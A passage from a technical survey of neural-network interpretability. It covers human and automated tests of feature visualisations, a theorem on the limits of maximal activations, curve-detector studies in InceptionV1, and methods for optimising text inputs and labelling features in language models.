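They analysed the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. Compared with no references, MACO images multiplied the odds by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it. These two figures did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the mask helps. The 2017 recipe multiplied the odds by about 1.3, not significantly different from no effect. By these estimates, someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 75% of the time with masked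 MACO images, 79% with unmasked ones and 66% with images from the 2017 recipe.

The result for the 2017 recipe agrees with the earlier occlusion test better than the significance tests suggest. Crowdworkers in 2021 improved from 60% to 67%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.35. Both studies are consistent with a small benefit from the older images, and MACO's benefit is clearly larger. People found the transformer harder to predict than the other two networks.

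But the experiment does not show that MACO images are better than photographs, because no group saw photographs as references. It also tested only class units, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". A participant who recognises broccoli in an optimised image knows which object must stay visible. Hidden units often respond to patterns that have no name, so recognising an object may help much less with them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same experiment, questions whether single neurons are the right thing to test and suggests repeating the experiment with meaningful directions in a layer.

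In an occlusion test of VITAL, Görgün and colleagues asked 42 people about four class units and nine hidden units of a ResNet50.

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |

VITAL ranks first, but the differences are small. If each person answered three questions per method about hidden units, the percentages correspond to 110, 112 and 120 correct answers out of 126. More importantly, nobody answered without references, so we cannot calculate the utility of any method. In the pilot for the MACO study, people reached 83% without references, so a score of 87% could come mostly from guessing.

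In a separate part of the 58-person study, participants rated how well optimised images of hidden units matched the photographic patches that most activate those units. VITAL's images received many more high ratings than MACO's, which is unsurprising because VITAL constructs its images to match the activations of such patches.

### Right answers for other reasons

Colin and colleagues object that people can solve the two-photograph test without understanding the unit. In one question from the 2023 study, the images that excite the unit least make it easy to conclude that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can rule out one of the two photographs without knowing what the unit does detect. To check for this, Colin and colleagues designed a version of the test that replaces the strongly exciting reference images with ones that reveal almost nothing about the unit. Anyone who scores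 well above 50% on this version must be relying on clues other than the strongly exciting images.

This objection fits what Borowski and colleagues observed. Three participants stressed how much the weakly exciting references had helped them, and scores tended to rise when these references were present. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer. But the objection cannot explain the whole advantage of photographs, because they also did better when people saw only one strongly exciting image.

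People's predictions are also an imperfect test of whether an image faithfully explains a unit. A reference image may help them predict because it resembles the photographs in the question, even if much of its content has no effect on the unit. Predictions may also fail to improve when people cannot make sense of a faithful image, for instance because it shows a texture too fine for them to notice in photographs.

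Predicting a unit's response does not necessarily help with practical tasks either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists a separate measure, debugging utility, which is how much more often people fix a model's errors when they have an explanation. The experiments above did not measure this. An optimised image that reveals an unwanted cue, such as the arm attached to a dumbbell, could be useful to an engineer even if it barely raises the average score on a prediction test.

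### Programs in place of human judges

Human tests are expensive. Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in InceptionV1 would cost about 25,000 dollars. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore gave the test with two photographs to a program. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge the similarity of two images as people do, and works in four steps:

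1. Measure how similar the strongly exciting query is, on average, to the strongly exciting references, and subtract its average similarity to the weakly exciting ones. Call the result Δ₊.
2. Do the same for the weakly exciting query, and call the result Δ₋.
3. Convert the difference into a probability of choosing correctly, p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)), where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets how confident the program is.
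4. Average p over 20 questions about the same unit.

Suppose the first query has similarities of 0.6 and 0.3 to the two sets of references, and the second has 0.4 and 0.5. Then Δ₊ is 0.3 and Δ₋ is −0.1. With α = 5, the probability of a correct choice is σ(2), or about 88%.

The program's scores correlated with human scores at 0.80 for single units, close to the researchers' estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98. The researchers then used the program to pick the easiest and hardest untested units in two networks, and tested these on 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the program made its predictions before anyone collected the human answers.

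The program let the researchers score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 ranked highest. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. An exploratory comparison found no systematic difference between a layer's own units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder, so choosing different directions did not help on this measure. All these scores were based on dataset examples, which the researchers chose as references because they had worked best for people. The results therefore do not show how useful optimised images would be for the same units.

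A high score means that a unit's images are easy to match by eye, but the unit may still contribute little to what the network does well. When the researchers followed a ResNet-50 through training, its units scored above chance before training began, apparently because they responded strongly to colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors for colours and shapes form first and that more complex ones later replace them.

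Other automated measures rate how much the images that excite a unit have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares its score with people's judgements in 1,000 questions about pairs of units. People agreed with the score 93.5% of the time when the two units' scores were far apart, but only 55.7% when they were nearly equal. Such a score can separate clear units from unclear ones, but cannot rank units with similar scores. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes separate measures for how clear the images' common theme is and whether they have several unrelated themes, and compares these measures with human judgements.

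A language model can also replace the human judge, as in the tests by Chiaburu and colleagues, though they compared the model with people on only two features. Like people, such judges can do well for the wrong reasons. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) finds that public data for testing automated explanations cont, in their structure, shortcuts that can inflate the scores. Papers that use those scores to rank sparse autoencoders, or the programs that explain their features, may therefore overstate how good the explanations are.

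## What a unit's strongest input leaves out

When experimenters replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones, people who had studied optimised images predicted a unit's responses hardly better than chance. Part of the reason may be that an optimised image shows only what activates a unit most strongly. That tells us little about how the unit responds to other inputs.

### Two functions with the same extremes

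Geirhos, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, formalise this point as a theorem. They assume a perfect search, which finds the input x_min with the lowest activation, f_min, and the input x_max with the highest, f_max. The task is to predict the activation f(x) for a new input x.

One option is to ignore x and always guess the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Every activation lies between f_min and f_max, so this guess is never wrong by more than half the range. To see whether we can do better, take two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1:

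f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| x | f(x) | g(x) | Midpoint guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, so someone who knows only these extremes has to make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5, one function is 0 and the other is 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for each, and any other guess is wrong by more than that for one of them. Each function also reaches one of its extremes along a flat stretch, but they could differ almost as much without it. If f rose to 0.01 at x = 0.5 and g to 0.99, each extreme would occur at a single point, and the functions would still differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5.

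The theorem extends this to whole classes of functions. Let D be any rule that turns the two extremes into a prediction D(x) for every input. For every function f in the class, there is a function f′ in the same class, with the same extremes, for which

max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

where the maximum is over all inputs x. No rule can therefore guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint guess. This holds for neural networks in general and for networks that fit some set of data as well as possible. It also holds for piecewise affine functions, which consist of flat or sloping pieces, as the functions computed by ReLU networks do. Even knowing that the function is monotonic, so that it never falls as the inputs rise (or never rises), does not help.

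Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for these classes, success cannot be guaranteed even at the easier task of telling whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the example, f(0.5) is closer to the minimum, while g(0.5) is closer to the maximum.

Better predictions require stronger assumptions about the function:

| What we know about the function | What the two extremes guarantee |
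|---|---|
| It is a neural network, piecewise affine or monotonic | Nothing better than the midpoint guess |
| It is convex (it never bends downwards) | No rule can promise an error below a quarter of the range |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | Better predictions only if the limit is low enough |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | In some cases, nothing better than the midpoint guess |
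| It is affine, with one input | Exact predictions |
| It is constant | Exact predictions |

Two points determine an affine function of one input, because its graph is a straight line, but they don't determine an affine function of two inputs. For example, when both inputs are between 0 and 1, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

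This failure comes from limiting each input value to a range. If we fix the input's length instead, the input that maximises an affine function is a rescaled copy of its weights, as with the first-layer kernels. The function's maximum and minimum then give the bias and the scale of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a constraint could make affine functions predictable. It does not solve the problem for deeper units, because their activations are not affine functions of the pixels.

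The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed at the worst input, and average errors can be smaller. Averaged over all x between 0 and 1, the midpoint guess is wrong by 0.375 for both f and g. A straight line between the two extremes is wrong by 0.25 on average, although its worst error is also 0.5. The theorem also allows for people predicting some units better than chance, because a way of interpreting optimised images may work for those units and fail for others with the same images.

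### Where optimised images and photographs diverge

The theorem does not show how often real units behave unpredictably between their extremes, so Geirhos and colleagues ran a separate test on an unaltered InceptionV1. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images for each with the 2017 recipe. They used class units because it is already known what those should respond to. For each layer, they listed the activations that every image produced and computed the rank correlation between pairs of lists, which is high if the same units are among the most active in both. They compared three kinds of pair:

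- two photographs of the same class (average correlation r_same)
- two photographs of different classes (r_diff)
- an optimised image and a photograph of its class (r_opt)

They then rescaled the last figure to

s = (r_opt − r_diff)/(r_same − r_diff)

The score s is 1 if an optimised image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, s would be 0.1 if the correlation were 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.21 between the optimised image and photographs of its class.

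The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A reviewer asked whether this happened only because optimised images are unlike the training photographs. The researchers repeated the comparison with baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but classifiers' accuracy on it is 10% to 15% lower. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled one another much more than optimised images resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result.

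Even with these controls, the test compares activations position by position, so it counts the same pattern in a different place as a difference. Photographs often have one main object near the middle, while optimised images tend to repeat a motif across the whole picture. This difference in layout may explain some of the gap. A low score in the early layers therefore shows that the network processes the two kinds of image differently, but not that the optimised image shows the wrong feature.

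A comparison by Görgün and colleagues supports the same conclusion for the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50. They mapped the layer's activations for five dog breeds in two dimensions, and the photographs formed five separate clusters. The images made with the 2017 recipe's Fourier method all landed in one spot, away from every photograph. VITAL's images landed in the middle of the correct clusters, which is expected because VITAL copies the activations of real photographs.

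Passing such a test would not prove that an image is correct either. Geirhos and colleagues note that if the training photographs always show cows on grass, a realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass even for a unit that responds only to the grass.

### Units that never fire on photographs

Some units have an optimised image even though no photograph in the dataset activates them. In an earlier version of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues found that these silent units made up between 2.28% and 4.36% of the units in several ResNets. The 2024 version omits this count but keeps the theorem and the comparison of activations.

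Suppose a ReLU unit has a bias of −10, and its weighted sum of inputs never exceeds 8 on any photograph in the dataset. Its output is then 0 on every photograph. Activation maximisation can also search other images, and it may find one for which the weighted sum is 30, giving an output of 20. That image correctly shows what would activate the unit, even though the unit contributes nothing to the classification of any photograph in the dataset.

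The optimised images of units that are silent on ImageNet look ordinary. The earlier version printed ten optimised images in a row, five of them from silent units, and readers had to check a footnote to find out which. A silent unit can't be identified from its optimised image alone, but running the network on the dataset would reveal it at once. A unit that is silent on ImageNet could still respond to other photographs.

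### What happens to a unit's activation afterwards

A unit's optimised image depends only on the weights between the pixels and the unit, but the unit's role in the network also depends on its outgoing weights. Suppose two units have identical incoming weights, and so the same optimised image and the same activation for every input. If one has a weight of 1 on the "dog" score and the other −1, the first is evidence for a dog and the second is evidence against one. If both outgoing weights were 0, the units would have no effect.

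Neuroscientists make the same distinction for brain cells. In a 1988 paper that Geirhos and colleagues cite, Lehky and Sejnowski used a network model that computes shapes from shading. They concluded that a neuron's function arises from both its receptive field (the inputs it responds to) and its projective field (the cells it acts on).

A visualisation can therefore be accurate about a unit and still mislead us about the network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, warn that a visualisation may lead people to assume that it represents all of a neuron's behaviour, that the neuron handles a clearly defined part of the task, and that the network as a whole behaves like the neuron. Testing the second assumption requires changing the neuron's activation and measuring the effect on the output.

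Someone can also deliberately alter a network to make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour, as Geirhos and colleagues show.

### A worst-case result and a working hypothesis

The main objection to the theorem is that it describes the worst case. It proves that misleading functions exist, but training on photographs might seldom produce them. Geirhos and colleagues discuss this objection and point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They cannot estimate how often this happens without knowing which functions training tends to produce, a question they leave open.

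They also tested the theory's prediction that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to interpret. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so they took photographs that strongly activated a unit, optimised them further, and measured how much the unit's gradient changed direction. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, those whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. A second measure, how far the optimisation path deviated from a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02). The researchers call the result preliminary, which is fair, since only one of the two measures supports the prediction.

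Another reply is that researchers don't have to rely on the extremes alone. *Feature Visualization* presents optimised images as one tool to combine with others. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploring a network, but not for confirming a conclusion about it. An optimised image can suggest what a unit detects, and researchers can then measure the unit's response to other inputs. They can also display images from several levels of activation instead of only the highest, a simple precaution that *Probing the Probes* credits to Fong and Vedaldi.

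### Ten curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (2020) is a thorough example of this approach. Cammarata and colleagues studied ten units in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b whose optimised images all show curves, each at a different angle. The images still showed curves when the researchers added a diversity term to make each unit's images differ from one another, so the units probably don't respond about equally to several unrelated things.

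But the researchers raised a concern that also follows from the theorem. A unit might behave quite differently at lower activations, or respond weakly to a second kind of image that never appears at the maximum. They did most of the detailed work on one unit, number 379.

They began by measuring how active the unit is across the dataset. It fires in 11% of cases, and strong activations are far rarer than weak ones. They then took random samples of images at each level of activation, including negative values before the ReLU:

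| Activation before the ReLU | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like the one in the optimised image |
| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, for example too flat or at a slightly wrong angle |
| Near zero | Straight lines, images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

The optimised image corresponds only to the first row. The other rows show that the unit's response weakens gradually as the curve becomes a poorer match, and that curves facing the wrong way inhibit the unit.

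Many of the photographs that activate the unit most strongly show clocks, so the photographs alone could suggest that it detects clocks. To rule this out, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer contributed to the weighted sum and turned the contributions into pictures, which showed curves. They made these pictures by optimisation too, so this check is not fully independent of the method being tested.

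Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. Nearly all the images that produced high activations were curves. But high activations are so rare that this result might not reflect the unit's usual effect on the network. The researchers therefore multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs. For example, an activation of 10 on a hundred images counts as much as an activation of 200 on five, because each adds 1,000 to the unit's total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

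That appears to leave 45% of the output to images in which a person saw no suitable curve. The researchers attribute this remainder to noisy images and labelling errors. Their pictures of the contributions revealed faint curves in many of these images, and Cammarata found subtle curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of images. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not relabel the images to find out how much of the remainder it accounts for.

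Photographs contain few clear curves, and nobody has recorded their angle or radius, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied both. Simple drawings raised the unit's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The drawings that activated it most had about the same angle and curvature as the optimised image. The unit responded to a wide range of radii, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

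The researchers used drawings of angles to test whether the unit would respond to any shape with lines in the right direction. It responded most to angles that resembled its preferred curve, and its response grew as they rounded off the corner. In another test, they rotated photographs and recorded the responses of all the curve detectors. Each unit responded most around its own preferred angle, and as one unit's response faded, another's began. There were some gaps between them. Units that respond to curves at two angles partly fill these gaps, and Gorton later found more curve detectors there using sparse autoencoders.

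These experiments measure the function at many points between its extremes, and so provide information that the theorem shows the extremes cannot. They also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that the optimised images did not reveal.

The most demanding check was to rebuild the detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of a small artificial network by hand to do the same. Its units responded to the drawn curves, across a range of radii and angles, roughly as the real ones do. Rebuilding a unit requires knowing much more than which input activates it most strongly.

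Further tests do not always confirm the first impression. Unit 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had puzzling responses to curves at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers now prefer to describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions.

The work on curves took months, although the researchers had expected a week. They write that they had understood the basics at first glance, from optimised images and photographs, and that the later tests mostly added detail. But curves are unusually convenient to study, because anyone can draw thousands of them and vary one property at a time, and the units are only a few layers from the pixels. A controlled set of inputs is much harder to produce for a unit that responds to something like dog fur.

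## Optimising inputs when the input is text

Gradient ascent works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts, which words cannot do. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that a pixel can go gradually from green to red, but nothing between the words "green" and "red" makes sense.

### A gradient step that lands between words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The later layers calculate with these numbers, so a unit's activation has a gradient with respect to the embeddings. But gradient ascent can lead to an embedding that doesn't match any token.

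Suppose a vocabulary has four words with two-dimensional embeddings, and a unit computes h(e) = e₁ − |e₂|. If we limit an embedding's length to 1.41, the length of the longest in the vocabulary, the unit's activation is highest at (1.41, 0), where it is 1.41.

| Word | Embedding | Activation | Distance from the best point |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.08 |
| blue | (1, −1) | 0 | 1.08 |
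| green | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 1.21 |
| grey | (−1, 0) | −1 | 2.41 |

At "red" the gradient is (1, −1), so a step of size 0.2 leads to (1.2, 0.8), which is not a word. The search ends at the best point, which is far from every word. Rounding to the nearest word gives "red" or "blue", and the activation drops from 1.41 to 0. Rounding misses "green", the word that activates the unit most, because it is further from that point.

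The same thing happens in real networks. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) optimised embeddings directly and found that their average cosine similarity to the closest real word was 0.24, an angle of about 76 degrees. After rounding, the optimised embeddings activated the neurons less than word sequences found by searching a collection of real text.

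### Mixtures of words

Poerner and colleagues also tried searching over mixtures of real words. Each position in the text gets a list of weights p, one for each word in the vocabulary, and the network receives the weighted average of the word embeddings. A softmax produces the weights, and gradient ascent adjusts its inputs.

But the best mixture may not resemble any single word. In the example, a mixture of half "red" and half "blue" has the embedding (1, 0) and an activation of 1, which is higher than any single word's. Choosing either "red" or "blue" at the end lowers the activation to 0.

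A technique called Gumbel-softmax pushes the search towards single words:

p′ = softmax[(log p + g)/τ]

Here g is random noise from a distribution chosen so that picking the largest entry of p′ is the same as drawing a word at random with probabilities p. The temperature τ starts high and falls slowly. Ignoring the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 and become about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The search can therefore explore mixtures of words at first, but has to settle on one word per position as τ falls.

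Poerner and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on 566,435 image captions. One part predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. Only the Gumbel-softmax version found five-word sequences that activated neurons more than the best sequences in the captions. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the best caption fragment was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The optimised sequence reached 13.32 and mentioned motorcycles as well as horses, so it showed a second kind of racing. Optimised sequences for the visual part rarely contained words such as "a" or "and", which are common in captions. This suggests that the visual part ignores them.

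Bäuerle and Wexler applied the technique to BERT, a much larger language model, with unpredictable results. They started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly. One run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570 but turned the sentence into gibberish, and other runs ended below their starting activation. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence.

To find out why, they tried every word of the vocabulary in one position. "Hands" activated the neuron most, but it had received little weight in the mixture and dropped out as the temperature fell. The only candidates left were three word fragments, and none of them activated the neuron strongly. "Green" would drop out in the same way in the four-word example, because the mixture of "red" and "blue" scores higher. In another case, the neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the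 most similar embeddings, so the gradient at those words was little help in finding "for".

The technique worked better when Bäuerle and Wexler used it to recover a sentence from the activations of a whole layer, especially an early one. This suggests that searching over mixtures is not inherently hopeless. A whole layer's activations contain far more information about the input than a single neuron's do.

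### Swapping one token at a time

The other approach keeps the input as real text throughout. If g is the gradient at the current token a, replacing a with token v should change the activation by about g·(e_v − e_a). Starting from "red", this estimate is 2 for "blue", 0.2 for "green" and −1 for "grey". The true changes are 0, 0.2 and −1. The estimate wrongly ranks "blue" first because the gradient is reliable only for small steps, and swapping a token is a large one. We can still find "green" by using the estimate only to shortlist words, then measuring the activation for each word on the shortlist.

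Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, built a search on this idea and added a term that favours readable text. For a text t of n tokens, they maximise

f(t) − λH(t), where H(t) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

f(t) is the unit's activation, and H(t), the cross-entropy, is low when a language model gives each token a high probability after the ones before it. In a large collection of text called the Pile, stretches of 12 tokens have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and the researchers count anything below 6 as reasonably ordinary text. They do not know in advance how much fluency to require, so they run the search for eight values of λ at once:

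1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens.
2. For each text, use the gradient to estimate the effect of putting each token of the vocabulary in each position.
3. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position, and make 32 variants of each text, each with one token swapped for a token on the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each value of λ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all texts but one, to help the search escape from local maxima.

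They studied one neuron in the tenth layer of the language model Pythia-12B in detail. The table shows some of the texts they found, with the first one shortened.

| Optimised text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| … to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
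| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

The neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, including the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example" also activate it strongly but would be hard to find by searching real text. At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimised texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

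Thompson and colleagues point out limits to this interpretation. Many unrelated texts produce activations up to 5, but above that level the neuron responds mainly to phrases about examples. The highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs, so a single run could easily miss the pattern. The researchers could not work out what one neuron in the third layer detects. Its optimised texts included words for components, numbered list items and the word "depending".

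They also compared their search with a scan of 100 million tokens, using random directions in several layers as targets. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the search reached higher activations than the scan. When they allowed only texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better. Optimisation therefore helps most with unusual text, and real text is already a good source of ordinary examples.

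### Labels written by language models

Optimised text has remained rare. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, a 2023 paper on activation maximisation for BERT, identified only two earlier attempts to use the method on language. One reason is the computing time. A search by Thompson and colleagues takes about 200 seconds per neuron on one graphics card, so a layer with 16,000 features would take 37 days. Scanning a large text collection also takes a lot of computation, but it records the activations of all features in a single pass.

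Most researchers therefore collect dataset examples and have a language model describe what the examples have in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) traces this approach to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features of language models, displays many of these descriptions. For example, GPT-4o mini described one feature of Gemma 2 9B as "terminology related to evolutionary search methods in feature selection".

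The top examples can contain a lot of irrelevant text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes cutting words from an example as long as at least half of the activation remains. The top examples also leave out weaker responses, so recent studies sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of activations. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's by predicting from the label alone whether the feature is active in new excerpts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a harder test, in which the model predicts how active the feature is in each document.

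The choice of test affects which labels look good. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), tests based on recognising known examples favour labels that are slightly too broad, while tests based on generating new examples favour slightly narrow ones. *SAEExplainer* (2026) generates five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not, and accepts the label if the first five activate the feature more on average. This test is lenient, because a label that is only partly right can pass it. A label can also score well on one test and fail another. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose labels scored above 0.9, although newly generated texts resembling the features' examples did not activate the features. For three of the eight, the way the new texts began may explain this.

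One can also optimise the label instead of the input. *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (Schulz and Fallows, 2025) represents a one-token label as a mixture of all tokens. A language model judges whether each word in a text fits the label, and gradient descent adjusts the mixture to make these judgements match the feature's activations, with a penalty for spreading the weight over many tokens. For a feature that marks animals, the mixture settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For one that marks mammals, it settled on "animal" until the researchers included enough other animals in the data, and then on "mamm". It never found "palindrome", because the judging model could not recognise palindromes even when given the right label. All of these features were artificial, so the method's value for real ones is unknown.

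### One neuron, several datasets

A label can pass tests on new text from the same source and still be wrong about other text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences most activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern that didn't hold in the others.

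The researchers then had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sets had been chosen. The sentences came from four datasets totalling 624,712 sentences.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, which Szegedy and colleagues had also found in image classifiers.

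Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes of the illusion: the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, sentences with similar content lie close together there, and people sometimes see patterns that are not there. The first two are enough to create it. Suppose each sentence is a point in two dimensions, and a neuron's activation is the first coordinate. If questions about songs cluster around (3, 5) in one dataset, and dated events cluster around (3, −5) in another, both clusters activate the neuron equally. If no other sentences activate it as strongly, each dataset's top ten sentences will share a topic, but the neuron does not distinguish between the two topics.

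Some of the patterns were real. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the activation rose. Such a trend would appear by chance in a single dataset only 1.7% of the time, and almost never in all four. The study used activations that summarise whole sentences and did not test sparse autoencoder features, but the concern also applies to the labels of those features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that ready-made labels come from other text and may describe a researcher's own data less well, and recommends writing new labels from that data.

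### Checking labels with optimised text

Optimised text offers another check, because the search is not limited to the sentences in one dataset. *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization* (Shabalin, Tan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of Thompson and colleagues to sparse autoencoder features. Most of the optimised texts matched what the dataset examples had suggested. However, one feature had seemed to detect statements that something is prohibited, but its optimised texts were mostly about meetings. The researchers concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong.

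Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *ContextBench*, using 205 features from two language models. They gave GPT-4o each feature's Neuronpedia label and top dataset examples, and asked it to write a text that would strongly activate the feature. GPT-4o's text activated the feature more strongly than the best dataset example for only 17% of features. Texts from the token-swap search beat the best dataset example for 95% of features and beat GPT-4o's text for 97%, counting only texts within a set range of fluency.

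Optimisation has an advantage here because it directly maximises the quantity being compared, so the individual cases are more informative. One feature responded mostly to the number "1", but its label was misleading, and GPT-4o wrote texts that barely activated it. For another feature, the top examples suggested recent celebrities, but optimised texts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly.

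Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined how well the search works on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. Swaps ranked highly by gradient were hardly more likely to raise the activation than other shortlisted swaps, though they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large gains. Runs from the same starting text often ended with quite different activations. Their method starts from texts that are likely under the language model, keeps several separate groups of texts, and alternates between choosing swaps using the gradient and using the model's predictions. It reached a higher activation than a plain token-swap search for 70% of features.

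They also questioned the need for fluency. Three people rated how clearly the optimised texts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to the plain search did not significantly change the ratings, but texts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer (a correlation of 0.645). With images, by contrast, unconstrained searches often produce noise with a very high activation. However, the raters could see a description of each feature and its top dataset examples, so they were judging whether they could recognise a known pattern, which is easier than discovering an unknown one from the optimised text alone.

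## Reading hidden weights with labelled features

Labelling a unit with an optimised image, a set of dataset examples or a phrase also makes its weights easier to interpret. A hidden weight connects two channels, and without labels we don't know what either represents. Once both are labelled, we might read the weight as meaning that a wheel in the lower part of a patch raises the activation of a car detector.

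### Images at both ends of a connection

*Visualizing Weights* compares the task to reverse engineering a compiled program, where one has to work out what each stored value represents and name it. Optimised images provide these names automatically. To study a unit, the researchers take the weight tiles for its most strongly connected input channels. They place an optimised image of the input channel at one end of each tile and an optimised image of the unit at the other. The tile then shows where in the patch the input channel's pattern excites or inhibits the unit.

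One can also divide the weights by position. At each position in a kernel, the weights across all input channels form a direction in the previous layer, and activation maximisation can visualise any direction. For a car detector, this gives images of windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. But a single image per position fails when the unit responds to several unrelated things there.

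Factorisation reduces the number of labels needed. The weight from channel c at position p is approximated by

W(p, c) ≈ A₁(p)·F₁(c) + A₂(p)·F₂(c)

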